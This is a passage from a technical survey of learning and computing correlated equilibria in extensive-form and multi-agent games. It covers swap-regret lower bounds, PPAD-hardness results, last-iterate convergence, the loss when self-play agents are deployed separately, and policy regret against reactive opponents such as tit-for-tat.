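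The guarantee also applies only to the player's mixtures, not to the single strategies it draws from them. A player that draws from a billion strategies a thousand times will rarely draw the same one twice, so swap regret allows a separate replacement for almost every episode. In hindsight those replacements would gain a great deal, so the record of actual play can have high swap regret even when the record of mixtures has little. Dagan and colleagues note that one-shot games require about N/ε² episodes when the player must commit to a single action. Their version for players who see only the payoff they received needs at least on the order of N episodes, even for coarse accuracy.

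### An adversary that no learner can beat quickly

Both 2023 papers show that, in one-shot games, any learning rule needs either nearly N/ε² episodes or a number that grows exponentially with some power of 1/ε.

The adversary of Dagan and colleagues arranges the actions as the vertices of a binary tree (separate from the game tree) and works through the root-to-leaf paths from left to right. In each episode it gives a reward of 1 to a single vertex on the current path, choosing deeper vertices more often, and 0 to the rest. A player that chose a vertex on the path would usually have done better one step further down. It could make up for this by staying at its vertex when the path moves to the other branch, because that vertex still earns rewards and the one it missed no longer does. The adversary therefore gives every vertex a twin and, halfway through the vertex's time on the path, tosses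 a coin to decide whether to reward the twin instead from then on. The player cannot know in advance whether it will get the chance to catch up.

This adversary does not fit directly into a game tree, where payoffs are linear in the sequence form. Such payoffs cannot be 1 for one complete plan and 0 for another that differs in a single move. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues found a way round this in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026, first posted in May and revised in November).

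In their tree, the player first picks one of k rows. The environment then picks one of n columns, and the player answers plus or minus. A plan is thus a row and a string of n signs. For each action in the one-shot construction, the adversary draws a random string in one of the rows. It then pays a plan in that row according to its agreement with the current string:

(matching signs − differing signs) / n.

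With 1,000 columns, a plan that copies the current string gets a payoff of 1. An unrelated random plan matches about 500 signs and gets about 0, give or take 0.03. The payoff is linear because it is a sum over columns, yet it singles out one plan almost as sharply as the one-shot adversary does. The number of strings of n signs that can all be nearly unrelated to one another grows exponentially with n.

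The strings are random, so the player cannot prepare for ones the adversary has not yet used. It might try a plan that partly matches several strings at once, but within each row the adversary uses the strings in a fixed order and never returns to an earlier one, so matching old strings soon stops helping. The proof turns any learner in this game into a learner for the one-shot problem with almost the same swap regret, so that regret must be high.

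Let d be the number of endpoints in the player's decision tree. The theorem says that no learner can guarantee expected swap regret below ε within

exp(c · min(d^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)))

episodes, for some constant c. An accuracy of 1/poly(d), meaning one over a polynomial in d, can therefore require exponentially many episodes. This holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and the adversary fixes its whole sequence in advance. Linear deviations are much easier to guard against: Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, keep total regret against them to order d√T.

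Because the exponent is 1/14, this result is about very large trees. With a million endpoints, d^(1/14) is only about 2.7. The theorem shows that no learning rule is efficient in every tree, but it gives little information about how long learning takes in a tree of moderate size.

### Computing an equilibrium instead of learning one

A planner who knows every player's payoffs can compute a correlated equilibrium of a one-shot game without learning, by solving a linear program. The same program for a game tree has exponentially many variables and constraints, so computing an equilibrium efficiently would require another method, if one exists.

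Computer scientists measure the difficulty of such problems with the class PPAD, which is defined using a huge directed graph. Each point in the graph has at most one arrow coming in and one going out, so a path that starts at a point with an outgoing arrow but no incoming one must end somewhere. A short program can compute the neighbours of any point, but the path may be exponentially long. PPAD contains the search problems that reduce to finding such an end. A problem is *PPAD-hard* if an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD, and *PPAD-complete* if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, and so is finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous function. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

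Correlated equilibrium looked easier to compute, partly because any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. The usual proofs of PPAD-hardness do not work for problems with this property.

In October, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) overcame this obstacle in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* by using a looser version of a fixed point. A *fixed set* of a function f is a finite set in which every point is a weighted average of the values that f takes on the set. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1 has 1/2 as its only fixed point. But {0, 1/3, 1} is a fixed set, because f takes the values 1, 2/3 and 0 there, and weighted averages of these cover the whole interval.

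A game of imitation connects fixed sets to correlated equilibria. Player 1 chooses a point x and player 2 a point y. Player 1 loses the squared distance between x and y, and player 2 loses the squared distance between y and f(x). In a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point. A player minimises expected squared distance by choosing the average of what it is trying to match, so in a correlated equilibrium each recommended x is an average of recommended values of y, and each recommended y is an average of values of f(x). The points that the mediator recommends to player 1 therefore form a fixed set.

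It remains to extract a fixed point from a fixed set. Consider the slowed-down function

f_α(x) = (1 − α) · x + α · f(x),

which moves each point only a fraction α of the way towards f(x). If k points form a cycle under f_α, they all lie within about kα of one another. The steps around the cycle also add up to zero. Because f treats nearby points similarly, each step must be nearly zero, so every point in the cycle is almost a fixed point of f. In a general fixed set, the points can be further apart. The proof therefore runs copies of f at several values of α side by side and requires the same averaging weights to work for all of them. At one of these scales the points involved must lie close together, and an approximate fixed point appears. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supplied this argument, which the researchers then simplified.

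The main theorem concerns two players who each choose a point in a d-dimensional cube and have quadratic payoffs, with a mediator who may mix only a limited number of joint strategies. For every power C there is a power c such that finding a correlated equilibrium with accuracy d^(−c), using at most d^C joint strategies, is PPAD-hard. The limit matters because without it, approximate fixed sets are easy to find by applying f about 1/ε times from any starting point and keeping all the points. An algorithm that can only query payoffs, one joint strategy at a time, needs a number of queries exponential in d / log d, whether or not PPAD problems are hard.

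A second theorem covers games whose strategy sets are polytopes defined by linear constraints and whose payoffs are linear in each player's own choice. Finding an equilibrium that uses at most polynomially many joint strategies is PPAD-hard at exponentially fine accuracy. The proof of hardness at polynomial accuracy relies on the *PCP-for-PPAD conjecture*, which says that it is already PPAD-hard to find values that nearly satisfy most of the gates in a network of simple arithmetic gates with loops. OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture, but the 17 November revision of *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* still states the polynomial-accuracy result as conditional until human experts have verified that proof.

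### Finding an NFCE in a game tree

The strategies in a game tree also form a polytope, but a special kind, so hardness results for general polytopes do not carry over to game trees. In November, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that finding an exact NFCE is in PPAD for any number of players with perfect recall.

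Their method has three steps.

1. Compute a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, a problem already known to lie in PPAD. With independent strategies, this is also an approximate NFCE.
2. Reduce it to a mixture of few joint strategies without changing what any player could gain from any deviation.
3. Solve a linear program for new probabilities on those joint strategies. If the first step was accurate enough, an exact NFCE exists among them.

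The last step matters because a game with three or more players may have only Nash equilibria with irrational probabilities, which can't be written as fractions. The method always finds an NFCE with rational probabilities. It also keeps the answer short. In the four-round haggle, the buyer and the seller each have 30 information sets with two actions apiece, and the bound limits the answer to 1,861 of about 10¹⁸ joint strategies.

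Finding an NFCE is therefore no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, up to polynomial factors. Cheval and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-complete for two-player games, but only when the size of the answer must stay within one of two limits. The first is (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) joint strategies, where dᵢ counts player i's actions, leaving out one at each information set. This limit is 961 for the haggle. The second is the larger of this number and 1/36 of the square of the number of positions in the tree. These theorems do not settle whether finding an NFCE of any size is as hard. They also do not rule out an approximation method whose running time is polynomial in both 1/ε and the size of the tree.

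Hidden information seems to cause much of the difficulty. In a *Markov game*, all players see the current state and choose actions at the same time, and those actions affect the next state. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds an ε-approximate NFCE in these games in time S · (AH/ε)^O(n), for S states, H stages, A actions and n players. With few players, this is practical in principle even for small ε.

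Full correlated equilibrium can't be computed just by working backwards from the last stage and assigning each state the average payoff of a correlated equilibrium there, because players can read their whole plans in advance. In Myerson's game, a player who has done so stops whenever continuing would give it only 2. The Markov-game algorithm therefore looks for correlated equilibria in which a player expects nearly the same payoff whatever its recommendation. It also draws the recommendations for different states independently, so reading ahead gives a player almost no reason to avoid a state.

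To find these equilibria, the algorithm tries every combination of payoff levels for the players and solves a linear program for each. Ten levels per player would give 100 combinations for two players and ten billion for ten players. The method also needs a central planner who knows the game, and every player must see the state, so it does not apply to the haggle, where only the seller knows whether the machine is sound.

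### Forgiving equilibria and learners that cooperate

The hardness results for game trees concern NFCE. They do not affect EFCE, for which efficient methods already exist.

The lower bound for learners does not apply to forgiving equilibria either. In the tree of rows, columns and signs, the player moves only twice. At a given row and column, there are only k possibilities for the earlier recommendation, so the repaired version of Hugh Zhang's rule has about k²n local problems and needs only polynomially many episodes. The adversary's success against learners depends on a stronger deviator, which reads the recommended signs for all n columns although it will visit only one.

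In deeper trees, the known forgiving rules may have to track exponentially many signal histories, but this doesn't show that every forgiving rule must. For a planner, finding a forgiving equilibrium is roughly no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, because repairing the advice each player gets after its own mistakes turns a Nash equilibrium into a forgiving one. The NFCE results don't settle whether finding a forgiving equilibrium is as easy as finding an EFCE.

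A bound proved against an adversary does not rule out success by learners that cooperate. The adversary may choose any sequence of payoffs, whereas in a game the payoffs depend on other players, who have no reason to act as the adversary would. Agents built by one developer could share their payoffs, compute an NFCE together and then play it. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* concludes that independent no-regret learning cannot reach correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. This is right for rules with a guarantee against all opponents, but the theorem does not cover rules that work only in self-play. The existing self-play rules are still too slow, though. Peng and Rubinstein point out that even the fast ones need at least about as many episodes as there are strategies.

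Computational hardness does apply to cooperating learners, because one computer can simulate all of them. In the games on cubes from the October theorem, if each episode adds one joint strategy to the record, no group of efficient learners can always get within d^(−c) of a correlated equilibrium in d^C episodes, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. The theorem of Cheval and colleagues for game trees is about exact equilibria, and a finite record of learning will rarely be an exact equilibrium, so cooperating learners might still reach an approximate NFCE quickly.

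## From joint training to separately deployed agents

Even if training brings the agents' joint record of play close to a correlated equilibrium, the developer still has to choose a strategy for each agent to use afterwards, usually its latest one or its average over the whole run. The convergence theorems cover only the joint record, so they guarantee nothing about either choice.

### Cycles that average out

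In matching pennies, Row wins if the two coins match and Column wins if they differ. If Row favours heads, a learning Column shifts towards tails. Row then shifts towards tails, Column shifts towards heads, and the cycle repeats. Over a long run, each player shows heads about half the time, as in the game's only equilibrium. But in almost every episode, at least one player favours one side, which the other could exploit.

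Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that such cycles are typical of zero-sum games. They studied *regularised* learners, which favour actions with high past payoffs but are penalised for extreme strategies. These include most standard external-regret methods. In continuous time, if some equilibrium uses every action, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different penalties. With fixed-size steps, the swings can grow. Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2025) recount in *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* that play then drifts towards strategies that hardly randomise under *exponential weights*, where an action's probability grows exponentially with its past payoff.

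The record still passes the equilibrium test because the test sums gains over all episodes. Always playing tails would raise Row's payoff in one part of the cycle and lower it by about as much in another.

### When the latest strategy converges

Most positive results concern two-player zero-sum games and optimistic learners, which use the last payoffs as a forecast of the next. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance from equilibrium by the *duality gap*, the total the two players could gain by switching to best replies. The strongest guarantee is a small gap for the latest strategies. A weaker one is a small average gap over all past episodes, and the weakest is a small gap in the best episode.

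Optimistic exponential weights shows how much these guarantees can differ. Cai and colleagues apply it to two-by-two games in which Row's equilibrium strategy uses one action with probability δ/(1 + δ), about 1 per cent for δ = 0.01. The latest strategies converge in each of these games, but only after the gap has stayed large for about 1/δ episodes. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of episodes is enough for every game. The gap in the best episode is guaranteed to shrink at a rate of T^(−1/6), so a developer who can calculate the gap could keep the best pair of strategies instead of the latest. Optimistic gradient descent avoids the problem because the gap for its latest strategies is of order T^(−1/2) in every game.

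These rates assume that players find out what every action would have earned. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) studies players who see only their own payoffs. Their average strategy can then approach equilibrium at a rate of T^(−1/2), but no uncoupled rule can guarantee a rate better than T^(−1/4) for their latest strategy. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 episodes for the average strategy and 100 million for the latest. When an opponent is close to equilibrium, the learner's actions are almost equally good, so the learner can infer little from its payoffs. The slowdown would disappear if players could see each other's actions. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) extends the T^(−1/4) rate to convex strategy sets, which include the sequence form of a game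 tree.

A developer could deploy the average strategy instead, but Fiegel and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to average strategies represented by neural networks.

Outside zero-sum games, the theorem on uncoupled dynamics rules out a general result, though some small games behave well. Chicken is one of the games that Wang and colleagues analyse. Two drivers who use exponential weights and start with exactly the same habits both end up yielding two-thirds of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, provided that their step size is below 8/3. If they start with different habits, one ends up always daring and the other always yielding. A driver that begins by yielding more than two-thirds of the time, against one that begins below two-thirds, will yield for ever. (With a fixed step size, exponential weights does not strictly have vanishing regret.)

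Even this kind of convergence does not help agents coordinate with partners they were not trained with. If a developer takes the daring agent from each of two training runs and puts both on the same road, they crash every time.

### What agents lose when they separate

Suppose that training in Chicken produces a record that alternates between the two outcomes in which only one driver yields. Each driver alternately earns 7 and 2, averaging 4.5, and neither could gain by deviating. The developer then deploys each driver with only its overall frequency of yielding, so that it yields at random half the time. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, call this the *marginal strategy*. Because the drivers now choose independently, all four outcomes are equally likely. They crash a quarter of the time, and each earns an average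 of (6 + 2 + 7 + 0)/4 = 3.75. Either driver could get 4 by always yielding, so the marginal strategies are not an equilibrium of any kind.

The loss depends on the correlated equilibrium the agents learned. The table compares this one with the two mediators from the one-shot theory.

| Joint record | Each driver's habit | Payoff together | Payoff when separated | Crashes when separated | Best reply to the other's habit |
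|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between the one-sided outcomes | Yields 1/2 of the time | 4.5 | 3.75 | 1 in 4 | Always yield, for 4 |
| One-third on each outcome without a crash | Yields 2/3 of the time | 5 | 4.67 | 1 in 9 | Any action, for 4.67 |
| Half double yield, a quarter on each one-sided outcome | Yields 3/4 of the time | 5.25 | 5.06 | 1 in 16 | Always dare, for 5.25 |

In the middle case, the habits happen to form the mixed Nash equilibrium, so the drivers earn less, but neither can gain by changing alone. The loss can be much larger in other games. In Moulin and Vial's three-by-three game, for example, separating the players lowers their average payoff from 4 to about 2.1.

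### What can carry the correlation

During learning, the agents' shared history correlates their actions. Once training stops and the agents go to different places, they need a substitute.

The simplest way to coordinate the agents is a public signal, such as a traffic light. After seeing it, each agent knows which strategies the others are about to use, so all of them will follow it only if it points to a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, the most a public signal can give both drivers is therefore 4.67 each. To reach 5 or 5.25, they need a mediator that recommends actions privately. In a game like Myerson's, the mediator must also release its recommendations one move at a time.

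A protocol can replace the signal with something the agents already observe. The rule "the driver on the right goes first" works without a signalling device, but only if every developer adopts it.

Agents from one training run could instead store their strategies from every episode and use a public random number to select the same episode each time, which would reproduce the whole training record. But anyone who knows the stored strategies and sees the number can work out what the others are about to do, so the method suits a team with one owner better than agents with competing owners. One of the learning rules that Fiegel and colleagues propose already uses a shared number in a more limited way, so that both players explore in the same episodes.

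### Partners from other training runs

*Self-play* trains an agent against copies of itself or against agents trained alongside it. Two independent runs of the same algorithm can end in different conventions. MacQueen and Wright's simplest example is a game in which two players each choose a or b and both earn 1 if they match. Agents in one run may learn to choose a and agents in another b, in which case a pair with one agent from each run earns nothing.

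Hanabi, a cooperative card game, became a standard test of this problem. Players see everyone's cards except their own and must give one another hints, so they need to interpret the hints the same way. MacQueen and Wright built a tiny version with three players. Player 1 sees which of two hands was dealt at random and sends one of two signals. Everyone gets 1 if the other two players both choose the action that fits the hand, and 0 otherwise. Across 30 runs of counterfactual regret minimisation with different random starting points, players in some runs learned to use the signals one way and players in other runs learned the reverse. When players from different runs were combined, they could lose almost the entire payoff.

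In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called *other-play*. It randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the game during training, so an agent gains nothing from a convention based on an arbitrary label. The agent then tends to prefer a distinctive option over one of several identical ones, even if its payoff is slightly lower. This helps only when there is some natural way to tell the game's conventions apart.

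Conventions also matter when players compete. MacQueen and Wright report that DORA, a self-play agent for the seven-player strategy game Diplomacy without messages, did well against copies of itself but poorly against agents that play like humans. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) isolates the difficulty in a game with three voters. Each votes 0 or 1. If all agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, each voter in the majority gets 1/2 and the one in the minority gets −1. It is an equilibrium for all three to vote 0 every time, and another for all three to vote 1. An agent that learned to vote 1 in self-play will score −1 in every episode against two strangers who vote 0, although all three are playing equilibrium strategies.

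Ge and colleagues ask when an agent can secure an *equal share*, which is 0 here, in such symmetric constant-sum games. They prove that, in the worst case, the agent can do so only if its opponents all use the same strategy and do not adapt too freely, and only if it learns how they play. When the opponents share a strategy that is fixed or changes slowly enough, the paper's algorithms come close to an equal share, with a shortfall that shrinks polynomially with the number of games. In the experiments, training methods from earlier game-playing systems, including methods that imitated the opponents and then used self-play, sometimes failed to secure an equal share even against favourable opponents.

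Older research tried to design agents that coordinate with copies of themselves and also adapt to unfamiliar players. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual approach as "propose, then adapt". In the CMLeS algorithm, for example, copies identify themselves by playing a sequence of actions that other players would be unlikely to match. If the other player doesn't match the sequence, the agent starts to model that player, and if the agent's rewards fall too low, it switches to a safe strategy. This identification step is a protocol in the sense above, and it can take a long time. DiGiovanni and Zell found almost no bounds on how much agents lose before they coordinate.

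### When self-play strategies keep their value

MacQueen and Wright identify a class of games in which self-play does prepare an agent for strangers. Let x be the agent's marginal strategy and y the marginal strategies of its training partners. If Y contains everything that new partners might play, choosing independently of one another, the agent's *vulnerability* is

V = u(x, y) − min u(x, y′), over all y′ in Y.

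This is the most the agent can lose by meeting new partners instead of its old ones. The baseline is its payoff with the old partners after separation, so in the alternating Chicken example u(x, y) is 3.75, not 4.5.

In a two-player constant-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has no vulnerability, because the opponent can lower the agent's payoff only by raising its own, which it cannot do in equilibrium. The theorem extends this argument to *polymatrix games*, in which every pair of players plays a separate two-player game. Each player uses the same strategy in all its games and receives the sum of its payoffs from them.

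If every pairwise game is constant-sum, losing the correlation does little harm. Suppose no player could gain more than ε by committing to a fixed action against the training record. A player's payoff from a fixed action is a sum over its pairwise games, so it depends only on how often each other player takes each action. The value of each player's best reply therefore stays the same if the players act independently, with the same action frequencies as in the record. Over all n players, these values add up to at most c + nε, where c is the constant total payoff. The players' payoffs under independent play add up to c, and no player's payoff exceeds the value of its best reply. So no player can gain more than nε by changing its strategy, and the strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

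An agent can still do badly against strangers, because an equilibrium may depend on a balance among several opponents. In MacQueen and Wright's game Offense-Defense, players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can relax or defend. In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes. If player 1 alone switched to attacking player 0, it would gain some amount β from player 0 and lose β to player 2, so it has no reason to switch. If both switched, however, player 0 would lose 2β. Player 0 is at risk because player 1 would want to attack it if player 1 were playing only against player 0.

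MacQueen and Wright therefore require *subgame stability*, which limits the gain from deviating in each pairwise game considered alone. (A "subgame" here is a game between two players, not a part of a game tree.) Few real games split exactly into constant-sum pairs, so the theorem also allows an error δ, the most by which any player's payoff in the real game differs from its payoff in the polymatrix approximation. Let γ be the most that a player could gain by deviating in one of its pairwise games, at any profile that is an equilibrium of the approximation to within 2nδ. If training produced a coarse correlated equilibrium, then

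V ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ.

The proof replaces the real game with the approximation, which changes each of the two payoffs in V by at most δ. In the approximation, the other players can do no more damage by coordinating than by acting separately, because each affects the agent only through their own pairwise game. That game is constant-sum, so the agent loses only what the opponent gains, which is at most γ. In Offense-Defense, δ is zero and γ is β, and the bound of 2β is exactly what player 0 can lose.

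For many games the bound is too weak to be useful. In Chicken, the players' total payoff ranges from 0 to 12, so every constant-sum game differs from it by at least 3 in at least one payoff. The theorem's bound on the loss is therefore at least 6, while individual payoffs range only from 0 to 7.

A second version of the theorem considers only strategies that self-play agents actually learn. This can make a large difference, as in Bad Card, a small poker game where a player who calls with a bad card loses unless both opponents fold. No sum of pairwise payoffs can express that condition. But folding a good card is never sensible, and once MacQueen and Wright remove those moves, the game can be written exactly as a sum of pairwise games.

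They tested this version on three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two rounds of betting. They used a fast variant of counterfactual regret minimisation to produce 30 groups of 30 strategy profiles from different random starting points. For each group, they used gradient descent to search for a subgame-stable polymatrix game that matched the payoffs when players from different runs met. δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which bounds the loss at about 0.026. The bound was between 1.9 and 3.1 times the largest loss they observed, so agents from different runs were nearly interchangeable.

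These strangers were fairly similar, though. They came from the same algorithm, and the most different pair in a typical group had outcome distributions only 22 per cent apart, on a scale where 100 per cent means no overlap. The measured bound does not cover humans or agents from other algorithms. In tiny Hanabi the same method gave δ = 0.5, so the bound was 1, which matched the agents' loss. γ was also high there according to the summary in the main text, but close to zero in the detailed results.

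### Success in multiplayer poker

Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, outperformed professionals at six-player Texas hold'em in 2019, although no theorem guaranteed that self-play would work with so many players. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players, human or artificial, stay in a part of the game that is close to a stable polymatrix game, but full-size poker is too large for them to check this directly.

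Pluribus also refines its strategy during play by solving the part of the game it has reached in more detail. In two-player poker, established methods ensure that this refinement never makes a strategy easier to exploit. With three or more players, the two-player argument fails because value can move from one opponent to another. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) proves the first conditional guarantee for independent players. After each refinement, their method computes an upper bound on how much the most that any single player can gain by deviating could have increased, and it returns to the original strategy if the bound is too high.

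Unchecked refinements made strategies noticeably easier to exploit in 80 per cent of cases in three-player Kuhn poker and 12 per cent in three-player Leduc poker. A safeguard designed for two players reduced these figures to 29 and 2 per cent. Li and Huang's test rejected every harmful update, but also rejected many harmless ones in Kuhn poker. With six players, the test took 27 seconds and the refinement itself took 170 minutes. However, the test's guarantee is relative to the original strategy and concerns one deviating player at a time. It does not limit an agent's loss when several strangers play differently from its training partners, which is what vulnerability measures.

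### Agents that keep learning and agents that stop

An agent that keeps learning after deployment has a guarantee that does not depend on who its partners are. Hartline defines vanishing regret as holding for every possible sequence of payoffs, so the guarantee applies whether the other agents learn, come from another developer or play badly. Morrill and colleagues call such an agent *hindsight rational*. They recommend hindsight rationality over equilibrium strategies as the goal in games other than two-player zero-sum games, because it concerns actual play.

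Suppose the Chicken driver with the fixed 50-50 habit meets a stranger who always dares. It earns 1 on average, while always yielding would earn 2, so its regret stays at 1 per episode. If a driver instead uses exponential weights with a step size suited to n episodes, Hartline's bound limits its average regret to 14√(ln 2 / n). This limit falls below 1 after 136 episodes, when the learner's guaranteed average payoff overtakes the fixed driver's. It falls below 0.1 after about 13,600 episodes.

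Against a partner that never changes, an agent with low regret does nearly as well as the best reply would, so it can learn a stranger's convention without help. When every agent keeps learning, the new record of their joint play again approaches an equilibrium, and the kind of equilibrium depends on the kind of regret they minimise. If only one agent learns, it keeps its own regret guarantee, but the record need not approach an equilibrium.

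The guarantee is an average over many episodes of the same game, and an agent can lose a lot early on. MacQueen and Wright's bound also covers the first episodes of an agent that starts from a self-play strategy and keeps learning. The agent must also randomise. Hartline shows that an adversary can defeat any deterministic rule by assigning a payoff of 0 to the action the rule is about to choose and 1 to every other action. The rule's total payoff is then 0, while some fixed action would get at least half the maximum. Regret also takes the other players' actions as given, which is a serious limitation when they react to the learner.

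Once an agent's strategy stops changing, the no-regret theorems guarantee nothing against new partners. The agent could play a *maximin* strategy, which maximises its worst-case payoff, but in Chicken this means always yielding and guarantees a payoff of only 2. Morrill and colleagues consider maximin too pessimistic for games with many players because it assumes that all the others collude against the agent.

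An agent with fixed weights may still adjust its strategy in response to earlier episodes it remembers, and its regret could then vanish. But the no-regret rule that trained it does not guarantee this, because the proof covers only the updates made during training.

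## Opponents who react to what the learner does

Regret is measured with the other players' moves held fixed, so a player can have low regret and still do badly if the others chose those moves in response to its own.

### Tit-for-tat

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. *Tit-for-tat* is a strategy for repeated play that cooperates in the first episode and then copies the other player's previous move.

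A player who cooperates with tit-for-tat for 100 episodes earns 300. Tit-for-tat also cooperates in every episode, and always defecting against those same moves would have earned 500, so the player's external regret is 2 per episode. But no strategy could have earned 500, because tit-for-tat would have answered the first defection by defecting in the next episode. Always defecting would have earned 5 in the first episode and 1 in each of the other 99, or 104 in total.

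A player who always defects has no external regret, because defecting is the best reply to each of the opponent's recorded moves. Defecting pays at least 1 more than cooperating against either move, so a player whose average regret is below ε can cooperate in at most a fraction ε of the episodes. Against tit-for-tat, that player's long-run average payoff is therefore at most 1 + 3ε.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed *policy regret* as a better measure. Let v(t; a₁, …, aₜ) be the player's payoff in episode t after it has chosen the actions a₁ to aₜ, with the opponents' reactions included. The two measures are

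external regret = max over a of Σ [v(t; a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − v(t; a₁, …, aₜ)],

policy regret = max over a of Σ [v(t; a, …, a) − v(t; a₁, …, aₜ)],

summing over the episodes. External regret imagines that the player secretly switches to a in each episode while the opponents go on reacting to its original moves. Policy regret imagines that the player had used a from the start.

| Play against tit-for-tat for 100 episodes | Total payoff | External regret per episode | Policy regret per episode |
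|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 1.96 |

Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can lower its external regret either by earning more or by provoking reactions that make every alternative look bad. For example, a player who always defects provokes its opponent to defect, and cooperating with a defecting opponent would earn 0.

### When a learner can keep policy regret low

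No learning rule keeps policy regret low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who punishes the player in every later episode if the player's first action was a particular one. The player cannot know in advance which action triggers the punishment, and cannot undo its choice afterwards.

The result changes if the learner's payoff depends only on its current action and its last m actions (m is 1 for tit-for-tat). The learner can then keep each action for a whole batch of episodes and treat the batch as a single episode. In batches of 30 against tit-for-tat, cooperation earns 90, or 87 after a batch of defection, while defection earns 30, or 34 after a batch of cooperation. A learner that compares these totals finds that cooperation earns more. But it must judge each action only by the batches in which it used that action. If it estimated defection's payoff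 from the recorded moves of a cooperative batch, it would again credit defection with 5 per episode.

Batches slow learning. Over T episodes, average policy regret falls as T^(−1/3), whereas average external regret falls as T^(−1/2). Suppose a learner has two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a standard rule for learners who see only their own payoffs. The bounds then guarantee average external regret below 0.1 after about 1,000 episodes. With m = 1 and batches of 30, they guarantee average policy regret below 0.1 after about 66,000 episodes.

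Batches do not help against *grim trigger*, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. If the learner tries defecting for one batch, it loses the opponent's cooperation in every later episode.

A learner sometimes cannot have both low external regret and low policy regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove this for a specially constructed opponent in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*. It is also true against tit-for-tat, where keeping external regret low means almost always defecting, but keeping policy regret low means earning close to 3 per episode, which requires cooperating most of the time.

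The same paper shows that two players avoid this conflict, and have low policy regret as well as low external regret, if both use *stable* no-regret rules, such as exponential weights. A rule is stable if changing the other player's last m actions barely changes what the rule does next. However, policy regret here compares the player's payoff with what it would have earned by switching to another action for only the last m episodes. Two exponential-weights learners in the prisoner's dilemma both end up defecting and earn 1 each instead of 3, yet neither has policy regret, because m episodes of cooperation would hardly have changed the other's behaviour.

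*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a more demanding measure, *repeated policy regret*. It compares the player with the best strategy in hindsight, which may react to past play and change slowly over time. If both players use tit-for-tat, the best alternative for either player would have been to defect only in the last episode. With the payoffs above, that would have gained 2 in total, so average repeated policy regret vanishes as the number of episodes grows, although average external regret does not.

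Liu and colleagues also show that a learner can keep this regret low only if the strategy it is compared with does not change too fast and neither that strategy nor the opponent has perfect memory. Limiting the opponent's memory to the last episode is not enough, because an opponent can store information in its own moves. Grim trigger, for example, can defect forever after a single defection by cooperating only if both players cooperated in the last episode.

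The paper gives two efficient algorithms. The first minimises a simplified version of the regret, in which the player deviates in one episode at a time. With two players, its guarantee holds only if changing the history never changes the probability of any of the opponent's actions by a factor of more than 8/7. For example, an opponent who cooperates 47 per cent of the time after a defection could cooperate at most about 53 per cent of the time after cooperation, which rules out anything like tit-for-tat. The second algorithm allows stronger reactions if the opponent looks back a fixed number of episodes, sometimes plays every action, and changes its strategy slowly. A tit-for-tat player who makes occasional mistakes meets these conditions. But after each episode the learner must find out the opponent's whole strategy, including replies to histories that did not occur, which few negotiating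 partners would reveal.

### Treating the whole interaction as one episode

A designer can also make ordinary regret account for reactions by lengthening the episode. Suppose that in a single episode, two players first play the prisoner's dilemma and then each choose between a big and a small joint project. Each earns 4 from the second round if both choose the big project, 1 if both choose the small one, and 0 if they choose differently.

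One strategy is to cooperate in the first round, then choose the big project if both players cooperated and the small one otherwise. If both players use it, each earns 3 + 4 = 7. A player who defects in the first round earns 5 instead of 3 in that round, but then 1 instead of 4 in the second, for a total of 6. Neither player can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium, and a record of such episodes shows no regret.

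Regret now accounts for retaliation, because the opponent's strategy for the whole episode includes its reply to a defection. If the learner treated each round as a separate episode, it would evaluate its first move against only the opponent's recorded first move, and cooperation would again have a regret of 2.

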